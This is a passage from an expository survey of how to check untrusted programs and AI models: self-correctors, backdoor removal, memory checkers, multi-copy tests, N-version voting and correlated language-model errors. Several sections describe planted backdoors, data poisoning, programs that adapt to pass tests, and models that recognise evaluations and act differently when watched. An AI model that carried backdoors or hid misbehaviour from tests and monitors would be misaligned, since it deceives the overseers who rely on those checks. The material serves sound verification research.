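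When use is spread over many inputs, two very different models can look identical to the evaluator. Both may give the right answer on every example, while on all other inputs one is always right and the other always wrong. The evaluator then has to give both the same estimated error rate. If the examples cover 40% of use, the true error rates are 0% and 60%, so the estimate is off by at least 30 percentage points for one of the models.

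Even in the favourable case, possible contamination increases the number of labelled examples needed. Estimating a score to within α takes on the order of 1/α² fresh examples. If *k* inputs account for nearly all real use and the model may have trained on the examples, it takes about *k* times as many, ignoring logarithmic factors. More are needed because a developer who has the examples can make the model err on inputs that happen to be rarer in them than in real use. The evaluator can estimate from the examples how concentrated the use is, and so does not have to know this in advance.

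Talwar then lets the evaluator draw fresh inputs without labels and run the model on them. This is realistic, since right answers are often harder to get than inputs. The fresh inputs help if the right function belongs to a known family with a self-corrector, such as the parities from the linearity test.

Checking that the model is close to some parity and agrees with the labelled examples is not enough, because a model could pass both checks by giving the right answers on those examples and computing a different parity everywhere else. The self-corrector exposes such a model by working out an answer for each labelled input from the model's outputs on fresh random inputs. These answers match the parity that the model computes elsewhere, so they disagree with many of the labels. The evaluator counts these disagreements, then adds the fraction of fresh inputs on which the model and its corrected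 version differ. With high probability the total is at least the true error rate, and it is not far above it if the model is close to some parity.

For parities of *d* bits, this takes a number of labelled examples roughly proportional to *d*, and about as many unlabelled ones. No evaluator can use many fewer labels, because the labels have to identify the right parity. With that many labels, the evaluator could often train a new model instead, but Talwar replies that training may take far more computation than evaluation. Researchers believe that learning parities is computationally hard when some labels are wrong, but his evaluator remains efficient. An organisation may also want several scores for one model that it already uses for many tasks.

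### Removing backdoors without finding them

A supplier can plant a *backdoor* in a model, a hidden behaviour that only certain inputs trigger. For example, a tax office might buy a model that flags suspicious returns with 90% accuracy. The supplier could then show tax evaders, for a fee, how a small change to the way they write their address makes the model pass their return. Under standard cryptographic assumptions, some backdoors are provably impossible to detect. Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues (2024), in *Oblivious Defense in ML Models*, showed that self-correction can sometimes remove them anyway.

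Their defence requires no assumptions about how the attacker built the model. The model must be accurate on average, which the buyer can check with a modest number of labelled examples. The buyer must also know what kind of function the true labels follow, at least approximately, and how the inputs are distributed. The attacker may choose the model and the input to attack, but cannot control the true labels or the data.

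Suppose the labels are close to a linear function of *n* real numbers and the inputs are uniformly distributed over a bounded region. A corrector can't simply split the input *x* into a random point *u* and *x* − *u*, because *x* − *u* may fall outside the region. For example, if the inputs lie between 0 and 1 and *x* = 0.1, a random *u* of 0.6 leaves −0.5. In modular arithmetic the corrector could wrap such a number back into the range, but here wrapping would change the answer.

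Goldwasser and colleagues choose two random points on a line with *x*, each uniformly distributed over the region. They run the model at both points and extend the line through the two answers to *x*. They repeat this several times and take the median, which a few planted errors cannot move far. The number of calls to the model does not depend on *n*. The correction needs no labelled examples, whereas learning a linear function from scratch takes at least on the order of *n*.

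However, extending the line magnifies errors. In a region with many dimensions, nearly all the volume is near the edge. In a 20-dimensional ball, only about one point in a million is within half a radius of the centre. If *x* is at the centre, the two random points are therefore both far away and often at similar distances. If those distances are 0.97 and 0.99, errors of size *e* in the two answers can produce an error of 98*e* at *x*. The guaranteed bound on the error grows in proportion to *n*. With 100 input numbers, guaranteeing a corrected answer within 1 of its target requires a model accurate to within 1/2,000 on most inputs.

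The attacker can still choose where the answer falls within that margin. If the noise in the true labels is harmless, a refined version uses labelled examples to estimate the attacker's bias and subtract it, so the corrected answers are right on average. A similar corrector exists for polynomials of degree *d*, but its errors can grow by a factor of about (*nd*²)<sup>*d*</sup>.

For yes-or-no functions of *n* bits, Goldwasser and colleagues can rebuild the whole model. They assume that the true function is close to a sum of parities with large coefficients, as is the case for decision trees that ask only a few questions. Any accurate model, with or without a backdoor, must have substantial coefficients for the same parities. A known algorithm finds those parities by running the model, and the buyer then measures their coefficients from labelled examples. For trees that ask up to log<sub>2</sub>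 *n* questions, this takes polynomial time, while the standard method of learning them from random examples takes more than polynomial time.

A more familiar defence, randomized smoothing, runs the model on slightly altered copies of the input and combines the answers. Goldwasser and colleagues point out that an attacker can corrupt the model's answers on all inputs near a chosen one without noticeably lowering its average accuracy. Their method runs the model at random points from the whole region, and a model that is accurate on average gives good answers at most of them. They consider their results preliminary evidence that the approach could work in practice. Using the method at the tax office would require knowing that fraud follows, say, a low-degree polynomial of the figures on a return, which nobody knows.

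### Why most language tasks have no known reduction

Correcting a summary of a contract in this way would require a method of turning the contract into several random contracts, each revealing nothing about the original by itself, and a rule for combining their summaries into a summary of the original. Nobody has proposed such a method for summarising, giving advice or writing a helpful reply. These tasks have no equivalent of adding two numbers and knowing exactly how the answer changes. They also allow many acceptable answers, so even if most rounds succeeded, their results might differ, leaving no most common answer to return.

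Paraphrasing does not meet the requirement either, because a paraphrase keeps the meaning of the question. That makes it much more like randomized smoothing than like a random split. A model that misinterprets a contract clause will probably misinterpret a paraphrase of it too. Talwar notes that shuffling the options of a multiple-choice question somewhat resembles self-correction. Shuffling can cancel out a preference for option A, but it does not help a model that lacks the knowledge to answer. Asking one model the same question repeatedly provides even less variation.

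Known reductions are usually for tasks that ordinary software already does well. The self-corrector would need 224 calls to a language model to multiply two numbers, so a more plausible use is to put it around a multiplication routine that a language model has written. If the routine passes the self-test, it can be wrong on some inputs without giving its users wrong products.

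## Programs that remember, adapt or hide behaviour from their tests

A self-corrector can correct a program's errors by majority vote only if the program's output for one input doesn't depend on earlier inputs. Self-testers depend on the same condition, as do result checkers that run the program on further inputs. These methods all treat the program as a mathematical function, with one fixed output for each input. Much real software doesn't behave this way. A database's answer depends on what users have stored, and an assistant that keeps notes on past conversations may answer the same question differently next week.

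Checks that never rerun the program don't need the assumption. Freivalds's check of a matrix product examines only the answer it receives, so it works even if the program remembers earlier runs, as long as the program cannot predict the random vector.

### How memory defeats the linearity test

Each round of the linearity test runs the program on *x*, *y* and *x* + *y*. A program with memory can return anything for *x* and *y*, then detect that the third input is their sum and return the sum of its first two answers. It passes every round, even if its answers are far from those of any linear function.

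The proof for one-bit outputs fails if the program remembers earlier inputs. The proof expands the product *f*(*x*)*f*(*y*)*f*(*x* + *y*) using the same coefficients *c*<sub>*S*</sub> for all three factors, which produces the sum of cubes. With memory, the third answer depends on *x* and *y* separately as well as on their sum, so it has no such expansion. The conclusion also loses its meaning, because *A Theory for Probabilistic Polynomial-Time Reasoning* states it formally in terms of the distance of a single function *g* from the linear functions, and a program with memory does not compute a single function.

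Changing the order of the inputs does not hide the test from a program that remembers them, because when bit strings are added without carrying, each of the three inputs is the sum of the other two. Shuffling many rounds together only makes the program do more work, since it can store all the inputs and compare each new one with the sums of earlier pairs.

A program with memory can also defeat the self-corrector. In the earlier example with *R* = 7, the corrector replaced 60 × 5 with four products of random numbers. A program that remembers the four products can add the parts back together, recognise 60 × 5, and return 3 instead of 2 for the last product. The total is then 14, so the remainder is 0 instead of 6. The program can do this in every round, which makes the vote unanimous for the wrong answer. The same program could still be right on every random input given on its own.

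The simplest remedy is to restart the program from the same saved state before each question. An operator can do this with software on their own machine but cannot confirm that a remote supplier has done it.

### Several copies that cannot communicate

*Program Result Checking against Adaptive Programs and in Cryptographic Settings* (Blum, Luby and Rubinfeld, 1989) extended the theory to programs whose answers may depend on earlier questions. Its remedy is to run the program on several machines that cannot communicate with one another.

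The linearity test shows why this works. Suppose an operator has two copies of a deterministic program, A and B. In each round the operator runs A on *x*, *y* and *x* + *y*, and runs B on one of the three, chosen at random. The round fails if A's answers for *x* and *y* do not sum to its answer for *x* + *y*, or if B's answer differs from A's on the same input.

B receives only one question per round, so its answer to every possible question is already settled when the round starts. These answers define a function *g*, whose distance from the nearest linear function is *d*. By the earlier theorem, *g* breaks the equation for at least a fraction *d* of the pairs *x* and *y*. For such a pair, if A's answers all match *g*, they don't add up and the round fails. If at least one of them differs from *g*, there is at least a 1/3 chance that the operator asked B that same question, in which case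 their answers disagree and the round also fails. A round therefore fails with probability at least *d*/3.

With two copies that remember, matching the earlier 0.5% chance of a pass at distance 10% takes 156 rounds instead of 50, and about four times as many calls (624 instead of 150).

The argument comes from interactive proofs with more than one prover. The intuition, according to *On the works of Avi Wigderson* (2023), is that it seems hard to cheat consistently. *Non-Deterministic Exponential Time Has Two-Prover Interactive Protocols*, by Babai, Fortnow and Lund, gives the general version. The verifier asks one prover all its questions, then asks the other prover one of them, chosen at random. If a round has 100 questions, inconsistent answers have at least a 1% chance of being caught in that round, and at most about a one in 23,000 chance of escaping 1,000 rounds.

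The provers may agree on a strategy beforehand, and Babai and colleagues point out that they may even communicate between rounds. Two copies of the same program are therefore enough, even if they share every mistake, because the second copy is there to hold the first to one fixed set of answers, which the linearity test can then check.

Fixing the answers also lets a verifier check more. With a single prover that adapts, a fast verifier can check the problems that a computer can solve with polynomial memory. Babai and colleagues show that with two provers it can check exactly the problems whose yes answers a computer can confirm in exponential time from a suitable proof.

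If the possible questions are short, a prover can instead write down all its answers in advance. A list for 20-bit questions has about a million entries, but no computer could store one for the 2,048-bit numbers used in cryptography.

In practice, the operator has to trust that the copies are separate. *A Multi-Prover Interactive Protocol for Certification of Resolution Refutations* notes that a verifier cannot check whether a prover has memory or whether two provers are independent. Even the timing of a message can carry information, so the theory either excludes this or fixes the schedule in advance. Two copies of a language-model agent that read and write the same files can communicate through them. The copies may also disagree harmlessly, because a language model's output is usually partly random.

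Passing a long series of tests also doesn't guarantee the later behaviour of a program that can change. It could compute a linear function for 156 rounds and a different function afterwards. The operator can make this harder by mixing real requests with tests. To compute a linear function at *x*, the operator splits *x* into two random parts and sends each to a different copy. Each copy receives one uniformly random input, as B does in a test, so that input doesn't indicate whether the request is real.

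### Checking a memory

Some components are meant to remember. A data store works properly when it returns the value most recently saved, so its answer to the same request should change over time. *Checking the correctness of memories* (Blum, Evans and colleagues, 1991) extended program checking to this case. Its checker sits between a user and a large, unreliable memory, and has a small, reliable memory. The checker receives the user's requests to store and retrieve values one by one, and the analysis assumes an adversary controls the large memory.

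An *offline* checker reports whether the memory worked properly only after a long series of requests. It adds a time stamp to every value it writes, and keeps track of two collections, one of everything it has written and one of everything it has read. Whenever the user retrieves a value, the checker reads it, confirms that its time stamp is in the past, and writes it back with a new one. Before storing a new value, it reads the old one. At the end it reads the whole memory once. If the memory worked properly, the checker has read every entry it wrote exactly once, so the two collections are the same.

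Suppose the checker writes 5 in cell A at time 1 and 7 in cell B at time 2. The user retrieves A, so the checker reads (A, 5, 1) and writes (A, 5, 3). The user then stores 9 in B, so the checker reads (B, 7, 2) and writes (B, 9, 4). If the memory works correctly, the final reading returns (A, 5, 3) and (B, 9, 4), and each of the four entries appears once among the writes and once among the reads. If the memory returns the old entry for B instead, the checker has read (B, 7, 2) twice and never read (B, 9, 4).

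The checker can encode each entry as a number and store the random product from the sorting check for each collection, instead of the collection itself. The reliable memory then holds only the two products, the secret random number, the prime and the clock.

An *online* checker verifies every value before the user receives it, which it can do with a hash tree. A cryptographic hash function turns any data into a short string, and nobody can feasibly find two inputs that give the same string. The checker hashes each cell, then repeatedly hashes the results in pairs until one string is left, which it keeps in reliable memory. To check a cell, it recomputes the strings on the path from that cell to the top. If the value was changed or is outdated, the top string differs from the stored one. For a million cells the path has about 20 steps, and every update has to change the strings along it.

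Boyle, Komargodski and Vafa, in *Memory Checking Requires Logarithmic Overhead*, proved that an online checker with small trusted storage must do extra work on each request that grows roughly with the logarithm of the memory's size. An offline checker does only constant work per request, apart from a final read of the memory, but the user may have acted on a wrong value long before the checker reports it. *Offline Authentication of Untrusted Storage*, by Clarke, Gassend and colleagues, combines the two approaches for file systems and databases.

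An operator could put a memory checker around the notes that an AI agent keeps between tasks. The checker would detect whether anyone had altered the notes or restored an old version, but not whether a note was false when the agent wrote it, because the specification only requires the store to return what it received. Nobody has an equally exact specification for how an agent's behaviour should depend on its past.

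### Backdoors that no feasible test can find

A faulty program with no memory can also pass its tests if it errs only on inputs that testers are very unlikely to choose. In a model with a backdoor, the supplier chooses those inputs. *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of a bank that buys a model for approving loans. The supplier can sell applicants a small change to their applications that triggers the backdoor.

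The paper proves two versions of its main theorem. The first applies to a bank that can only run the model. If one-way functions exist, any training method has a backdoored version whose models the bank cannot feasibly distinguish from honestly trained ones. Most of cryptography already depends on these hard-to-invert functions. Without the supplier's secret key, it is infeasible to find even one input on which the backdoored model and the original differ.

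In the second version, the bank also has the training data and all the model's weights (the numbers set during training). By the theorem, the bank still cannot detect the backdoor in polynomial time, assuming that certain problems about lattices (regular grids of points in many dimensions) are hard in the worst case. Many cryptographic systems designed to withstand quantum computers rely on the same kind of problem.

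The second version covers particular training methods for networks with a single hidden layer, and Goldwasser and colleagues call it a proof of concept. It does not show that anyone can hide a backdoor this well in a large language model, or that any model in use has one. It also leaves open whether a buyer can disable a backdoor without finding it, as self-correction does for some simple functions. Adding random noise to the input can help if the buyer knows how large a change to the input the backdoor needs, but more noise makes the model less accurate.

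The theorem also does not weaken a sound check of each answer. If a model with a backdoor multiplies matrices, Freivalds's check will catch a wrong product with the usual probability, because the check's guarantee covers every input. The bank has no such check, since nothing in a loan application proves that approving it is wrong.

Attackers who can only tamper with training examples have less power. In *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic*, Kaneko (2026) studies backdoors in which the secret rule for what counts as a trigger reaches the model only through the labels of poisoned examples. The backdoor works only if the model learns that rule from the labels during training, so an attacker cannot install a rule that is too hard to learn. If the model can learn it, a defender with as many labelled examples as the attacker used can run the same training and learn it too.

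Experiments on four language models with 7 to 9 billion parameters fit this argument. When the secret was a single position in the input, the attacker's and the defender's success rose together as they used more examples. When the secret made the rule computationally hard to learn, both stayed at chance. But the defender needs examples of inputs that trigger the backdoor, and having the model's weights does not provide them. Kaneko's result is about reconstructing a trigger rule from such examples, so a buyer can't use it to determine whether a model has a backdoor.

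### Models that recognise a test

A language model may behave differently in tests even though nobody planted a backdoor, because test scenarios often contain signs that they are artificial and the model can respond to them. In September 2025, OpenAI and Apollo Research, an organisation that tests AI models for deception, reported that one model's written reasoning showed awareness of being tested in 2% of cases early in training and 20.6% later. They also found evidence that this awareness makes covert actions, such as secretly breaking a rule, less common.

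A model that recognises tests can look safer than it is. Suppose a model breaks a rule in 5% of cases when it takes the situation for real, and never when it recognises a test. The measured rate is 4.9% if it recognises 2% of tests, and about 4.0% if it recognises 20.6%. A developer comparing the two results would see an improvement of almost a fifth, although the model's behaviour in real use had not changed.

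The true effect could be larger, because a model may recognise a test without writing that it has. If the model in this example recognised 90% of tests, the measured rate would be only 0.5%. The effect could also be smaller, because a model may mention that it could be in a test and then act as it would have anyway.

Running separate copies does not solve this problem, because a model that recognises a test from the question alone needs no memory, and a second copy will recognise the same question. In the theory's terms, the model can be a fixed function whose errors fall outside the inputs that testers use. The test inputs therefore have to look like real ones.

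### Checking real use instead

Operators can check the model's answers to real requests, so that there is no separate test for it to recognise. This works best if they check every answer before anyone acts on it, because a model that behaves well only when someone is checking would then behave well all the time.

If checking every answer is too expensive, the operator can check a random sample, which should be chosen after the model has answered. Sampling finds frequent errors well but often misses rare ones. If the operator checks 1% of answers and every check is reliable, the chance of missing a single bad answer is 99%. The chance of missing every bad answer falls to 37% if there are 100 of them, and below 1% if there are 500. Even one missed error may cause serious harm if it leads to an action that cannot be undone, such as a large payment.

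Real requests also arrive without reference answers. The bank would learn that an approval was a mistake only when the borrower stopped paying, and it would never learn which rejected applicants would have repaid.

Some checks also need extra calls to the model, for example with a paraphrase of a customer's question, and these calls may be recognisable as tests. The model can learn from the checks if the operator returns rejected answers and asks it to try again. A model that keeps a record of which answers passed could, over many requests, find the errors the checks miss.

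## Independent versions, voting and models that review their own answers

*N-version programming*, which Liming Chen and Algirdas Avizienis proposed in the 1970s, runs *N* different programs on each input. Separate programmers write these versions from the same specification, and a small program called a voter passes on the majority's answer. Comparing the answers of identical copies cannot reveal bugs in the program, because every copy has the same ones. A self-corrector also takes a vote, but it runs a single program on random inputs. N-version programming needs no random self-reduction, so it can be used for many more tasks.

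Two versions are enough if the system only has to detect a difference between their outputs. In the Airbus A310, two programs controlled the wing slats and flaps, and the system disconnected itself if their outputs differed by too much. Swedish State Railways ran two signalling programs around Gothenburg and turned the signals red when the results differed.

The expected benefit depends on how often the versions fail together. If each of two versions fails on one input in 1,000, and their failures are independent, both fail on one input in a million. Engineers had long assumed that failures were independent in hardware, where parts mostly fail by wearing out. Software doesn't wear out, so its failures come from design mistakes, and two programmers can make the same mistake.

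### Twenty-seven versions and a million inputs

Knight and Leveson tested this assumption in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (1986). Twenty-seven students at the University of Virginia and the University of California, Irvine, each wrote a program for a simple anti-missile system, which reads radar reflections and decides whether to launch an interceptor. The students were told not to discuss the project with each other. Each program had to pass 200 random tests before Knight and Leveson accepted it.

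They then ran all 27 programs on a million random inputs. The reference answers came from a 28th program that had already been through several million tests. A program failed on an input if any of its 241 results differed from the reference answers.

The versions were very reliable. Six never failed, and the worst failed on just under 1% of the inputs. But at least two versions failed on each of 1,255 inputs, and eight failed on each of two inputs. If the versions had failed independently at their measured rates, about 127 inputs would have had more than one failure. The actual number is about 100 standard deviations higher, so chance cannot explain the difference.

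Some pairs were much worse than this average. One version from Virginia failed on 323 inputs, and one from Irvine failed on 936, including all 323 that the Virginia version failed on. If their failures had been independent, the two versions would probably never have failed together in a million tests.

The programs contained 45 faults, and about half involved two or more versions. For example, the specification required the programs to test whether three points lie on a straight line. Some students checked only whether the angle at one point was zero and forgot that it could also be 180 degrees. This mistake caused 231 failures in one version and 37 in another, and whenever the second version failed, so did the first. Knight and Leveson attribute the mistake to a poor grasp of geometry, since the specification was clear.

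Voting still reduced the average failure rate by a factor of roughly 18. In a later article, Knight and Leveson put the rate at 0.0007 for a single version and 0.00004 for three versions that vote. If the versions had failed independently, voting would have reduced the rate by a factor of more than 600.

### The dispute

Avizienis and several of his former students objected that the experiment did not follow proper N-version programming. Knight and Leveson quote and answer them in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*. The critics argued that the students had not been required to follow a development method, that 200 acceptance tests were too few, and that the task was too small to allow much diversity. They also cited their own experiment at UCLA, in which six teams wrote a flight-control program in six languages. Of the 82 faults removed before acceptance, only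 one pair was identical.

Knight and Leveson replied that counting identical faults does not measure how often versions fail together. Many of the coincident failures in their experiment came from faults that looked unrelated and were in different parts of the programs. The UCLA group had not published failure rates or tested for independence. Its specification was 64 pages long and prescribed many of the algorithms, so its teams had less room to differ than teams working from the short Virginia specification.

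The strongest evidence for Knight and Leveson's position is a NASA experiment with 20 versions from four universities. It used a development method close to UCLA's, one of the critics took part, and it also found that the versions did not fail independently. *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (2026) reports that Les Hatton found the same in a study with a different task, but thought several versions could still be worth having. The critics may be right that a stricter process reduces the number of shared failures, but a controlled comparison would be needed to show this, and nobody had done one when Knight and Leveson replied.

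For the most critical systems, no experiment of practical size could show whether independently developed versions fail independently. American aviation rules are usually taken to allow at most one failure of a critical system in a billion hours. Observing one such failure would take over 100,000 years of testing on average. Butler and Finelli, in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability*, conclude that experiments cannot justify assuming independence at this level of reliability, and that the other arguments for it are too weak to make it an axiom.

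### Why separate programs fail together

A year before Knight and Leveson's journal article, Eckhardt and Lee (1985) explained in *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software* that programs can fail together even if their programmers never communicate, because some inputs are harder than others. Let θ(*x*) be the chance that a randomly chosen version fails on input *x*, where the choice is from all the versions that programmers might write. The chance that a random version fails on a random input is then the mean of θ(*x*) over the inputs that occur in use.

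Now pick two versions independently. On a fixed input *x*, the chance that both fail is θ(*x*) × θ(*x*), so the chance that both fail on a random input is the mean of θ(*x*)². The difference between this and the square of the mean is the variance of θ:

mean of θ(*x*)² − (mean of θ(*x*))² = variance of θ(*x*).

A variance is never negative, so on average two versions fail together at least as often as independence predicts. The two rates are equal only if θ is the same for practically every input, which would mean that all inputs are equally hard.

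Suppose θ is 0.1 on 1% of inputs and 0 on the rest. A single version fails with probability 0.01 × 0.1 = 10<sup>−3</sup>. If failures were independent, two versions would fail together with probability 10<sup>−6</sup>. The actual probability is 0.01 × 0.1² = 10<sup>−4</sup>, which is 100 times higher. If one version fails, the input must be one of the hard ones, where the other version also has a 10% chance of failing.

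With three versions and a majority vote, the system fails on a hard input with probability 3 × 0.1² − 2 × 0.1³ = 0.028, so its overall failure rate is 2.8 × 10<sup>−4</sup>. Voting cuts the failure rate by a factor of 3.6, compared with over 300 if the versions failed independently. In one of Eckhardt and Lee's examples, a failure rate of one in a billion requires 17 versions instead of the 5 that would be enough if failures were independent.

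Adding versions helps only on inputs where most versions are right. Let θ(*x*) be the probability that a randomly chosen version fails on input *x*. As the number of versions *N* grows, the majority is almost always right if θ(*x*) is below 1/2 and almost always wrong if it is above 1/2. The failure rate therefore approaches the share of inputs with θ above 1/2, plus half the share with θ exactly 1/2. If programmers usually misread one clause of the specification, adding versions makes the vote more likely to be wrong on inputs that depend on that clause.

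The result is an average over all possible pairs, and a particular pair can fail on completely different inputs. It also assumes that both versions come from the same population. If they come from two populations with failure chances θ<sub>A</sub> and θ<sub>B</sub>, the chance that both fail is the product of the two means plus the covariance of θ<sub>A</sub> and θ<sub>B</sub>. This covariance could be negative if the inputs that are hard for one population are easy for the other. An engineer who wants to benefit from diversity should therefore look for versions with different weaknesses, and using different authors may not be enough to get them.

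### Language models make similar mistakes

Extra versions used to be expensive, but a language model can write ten programs in a few minutes, and a user can ask several companies' models the same question. *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code* (2026) points out that earlier research measured whether generated programs were correct and how much they differed, but not whether they failed independently. There is more evidence about whether models fail independently when they answer questions directly.

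*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared 71 models on about 14,000 multiple-choice questions with four options each. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong option 60% of the time on average, against 33% if they had picked among the wrong options at random. On a second set of 12,000 questions, most with ten options, pairs drawn from 349 models agreed on 42% of their shared errors, against about 13% at random. Models from the same company agreed more often, and so did pairs of more accurate models, even when they came from different companies and had different architectures.

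These percentages are not directly comparable to Knight and Leveson's, because they measure how often two models give the same wrong answer when both are wrong. Some matches may come from tempting wrong options, which would attract people too. Others may come from mistakes in the reference answers, because accurate models will agree on a right answer that the data mark as wrong. But voting cannot remove matching errors.

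Later studies found the same problem on other tasks. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) compared the forecasts of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 questions about future events. The correlations between their errors ranged from 0.74 to 0.82, while those between human forecasters are typically 0.1 to 0.3. Averaging the forecasts of three equally good forecasters reduces the variance of the error by only 15% if their errors have a correlation of 0.77, compared with 53% at a correlation of 0.2 and 67% with no correlation.

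In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), a majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, while the best single model scored 90.5%. At least one model was right on 98.4% of questions, but voting gave no way to tell which one. When models failed on the same question, they chose the same wrong answer 87% of the time on average. Finding the best model requires questions with known answers, so a user without them might still prefer the vote to a model picked at random.

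### Voting over repeated samples

A single language model can also supply the votes, because its output is partly random. In 2022, Xuezhi Wang and colleagues at Google had a model work through a problem many times and took the most common final answer, a method they called *self-consistency*. On a set of school mathematics problems, this raised the accuracy of PaLM, Google's largest model at the time, from about 56% to 74%.

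Eckhardt and Lee's formula also shows how much voting among a model's samples can help, if θ(*x*) is now the chance that one sample is wrong on question *x*. Suppose each question has two possible answers, and each sample has a 30% chance of being wrong on four fifths of the questions and a 60% chance on the rest.

| Number of samples | Error on easier questions | Error on harder questions | Overall error |
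|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30% | 60% | 36% |
| 3 | 22% | 65% | 30% |
| 15 | 5% | 79% | 20% |
| Very many | 0% | 100% | 20% |

Most of the gain comes from the first few samples. Around 30 samples would bring the overall error down to about 18%, but after that the vote loses more accuracy on the harder questions than it gains on the easier ones. Further samples therefore make the vote more consistent but not more accurate, and near-unanimous agreement does not prove that an answer is right.

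If a question has many possible answers, the right one can win a vote by being more common than any single wrong one. When a model is right 40% of the time, the right answer will win if the errors are spread evenly over six wrong answers, but not if they are all the same wrong answer.

Repeated sampling helps more when a result checker, rather than a vote, picks the answer. Brown and colleagues, in *Large Language Monkeys* (2024), found that the chance of getting at least one right sample kept rising over hundreds or thousands of samples, while the accuracy of majority voting levelled off. A result checker can find a single right answer that a vote among a hundred samples would discard.

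### Weighing programs by how they behave

Programs have an advantage over other answers because anyone can run them on new inputs and compare the results. *ExeCRE* (Dong, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) uses this to choose among programs written by a language model. The model writes ten simple, slow programs for the same task, and ExeCRE runs them all on about 300 random inputs. It then estimates each program's reliability from the pattern of agreement among their outputs, without any reference answers.

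Their example shows why a plain vote is not enough. A shop accepts a coupon if the customer spends at least 25 and buys at least 3 items. Programs A, B and C are correct. D and E mistakenly require the customer to spend more than 25, and F and G mistakenly require more than 3 items.

| Spent | Items | Programs that are wrong | Majority |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25 | 5 | D, E | Right |
| 40 | 3 | F, G | Right |
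| 25 | 3 | D, E, F, G | Wrong |

On the last input, two different mistakes lead to the same wrong answer, so the correct programs lose the vote four to three. Over all three inputs, the correct programs' average agreement with the whole group is 13/21, only slightly higher than the others' 11/21.

ExeCRE instead uses the Dawid–Skene method, originally a way to combine judgements from people of unknown reliability. The method estimates whether the majority is right on each input and how often each program errs. It uses each set of estimates to improve the other, and repeats this until the estimates settle. In the example, A, B and C always behave alike, so the method can treat them as reliable and conclude that the majority was wrong on the last input.

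Dong and colleagues tested ExeCRE on 182 competition problems. ExeCRE adopts the best program as a source of reference answers only if the program's estimated reliability is at least 95%. With programs written by DeepSeek-V3.2, 87% of the adopted programs were correct, about the same as with simple voting. But ExeCRE adopted a correct program in 69% of the cases where it should have, compared with 60% for voting.

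The method assumes that programs err independently given the state of each input, which is doubtful for ten programs written by the same model. Dong and colleagues therefore checked whether ExeCRE adopted wrong programs more often when the wrong ones all behaved alike. It did not, but in those cases only about two of the ten programs were wrong on average, so the result gives little reassurance about problems where most of the programs share a mistake.

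### Review without outside feedback

A user can ask the model to review its answer instead of asking for more answers. If the answer relies on a mistaken belief, the review may rely on it too. Kim and colleagues found a related problem when one model graded others by comparing their answers with its own. The grader overstated the accuracy of weaker models, because it marked their wrong answers as right whenever it had made the same mistake.

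Review can also lower accuracy, because the model may replace a right answer with a wrong one. Suppose a model answers 90% of questions correctly, and a review repairs 30% of its wrong answers but spoils 5% of its right ones. The review adds 3 percentage points and removes 4.5, so accuracy falls to 88.5%. At this starting accuracy, a review raises accuracy only if it is more than nine times as likely to repair a wrong answer as to spoil a right one.

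In 2023, Jie Huang and colleagues at Google DeepMind and the University of Illinois reported in *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet* that GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and other models of the time generally failed to improve their answers to reasoning problems by reviewing them, and often made them worse. Some earlier studies had reported gains, but they had used the reference answers, which aren't available in real use, to stop the review as soon as the model was right.

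Developers then began to train models to review their own answers. In work published at a 2025 conference, Aviral Kumar and colleagues at Google DeepMind rewarded a model for improving on its first attempt at mathematics problems. Before this training, the model's accuracy fell by about 11 percentage points on its second attempt, and afterwards it rose by about 4. The Chinese company DeepSeek reported in January 2025 that a model trained only on whether its final answers were right had learned to go back over its own steps. Such *reasoning models* do much of their reviewing before they answer, so their first answer already benefits from it.

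In one of two cases of review by newer models, Dong and colleagues asked DeepSeek-V3.2 whether programs were correct. 94% of the programs it approved were correct, but it approved only 45% of the correct ones. A user could put some trust in its approval but conclude little from a rejection.

In the same study, TextGrad, a method in which a language model repeatedly criticises and revises its code, raised GPT-5.2's success rate from 62.7% to 69.9%, so review by a model is no longer generally harmful. However, on 113 of the 182 problems, TextGrad criticised code that was already correct. That is about as many problems as GPT-5.2 had solved at the first attempt. Most of these needless revisions must have left the code correct, since the success rate rose. Some of the problems may have been in GPT-5.2's training data, because they predate its cutoff.

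### Review with outside feedback

Outside feedback gives the model information that it did not produce, such as an error message, a failed test or a rejected proof. The value of this feedback depends on how reliable it is. Running a program shows what the program does, but if the model also wrote the tests, the expected results still come from the model.

ConTested, another method in Dong and colleagues' comparison, has the model write both code and tests and revise them together. It lowered GPT-5.2's success rate from 62.7% without review to 55.6%. ConTested's inventors had used a stronger model or a person to correct the tests, but Dong and colleagues left this step out to make the comparison fair. With tests from the programs that ExeCRE had judged reliable, the success rate rose to 72.8%, and the number of problems with needless criticism fell from 113 to 14. Qwen2.5-Coder, an older model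 whose training data end before the problems appeared, improved only from 31.5% with TextGrad to 32.5%.

### Agents that can repair failures but don't notice them

In these experiments, someone always started the review, but a program that runs unattended has to detect its own failures before anyone can repair them. Cao, Deng and Kersting measured detection and repair separately in *Blind to What They Can Fix* (2026).

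In one study, AI agents wrote programs for five tasks and improved them over many rounds. Three tasks were video games (Seaquest, Kangaroo and Craftax). The fourth was adding and removing servers as demand changed, and the fifth, AppWorld, was compiling a daily report from simulated apps. The finished programs ran without the agents. The instructions for some programs required the agent to write down the assumptions behind its rules and include a check of each one at every step.

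Cao and colleagues then changed the environment in ways that left the task possible. They had a model design nearly all the changes in isolated sessions, without having seen the programs. They counted a program as failed if it kept less than half of its original performance, and counted the failure as missed if the program's checks raised an alarm in fewer than half of its runs. The table gives the results for Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. The outcome rule raises an alarm when the number of successes in a run falls below half its usual level. The general monitor learns the normal ranges of many recorded quantities from 20 ordinary runs.

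| Task | Failures | Missed by the program's own checks | Missed by the outcome rule | Missed by the general monitor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Seaquest | 168 | 52% | 7% | 5% |
| Kangaroo | 22 | 55% | 9% | 18% |
| Servers | 25 | 64% | 8% | 0% |
| AppWorld | 28 | 89% | Not available | 61% |
| Craftax | 8 | 0% | 25% | 0% |

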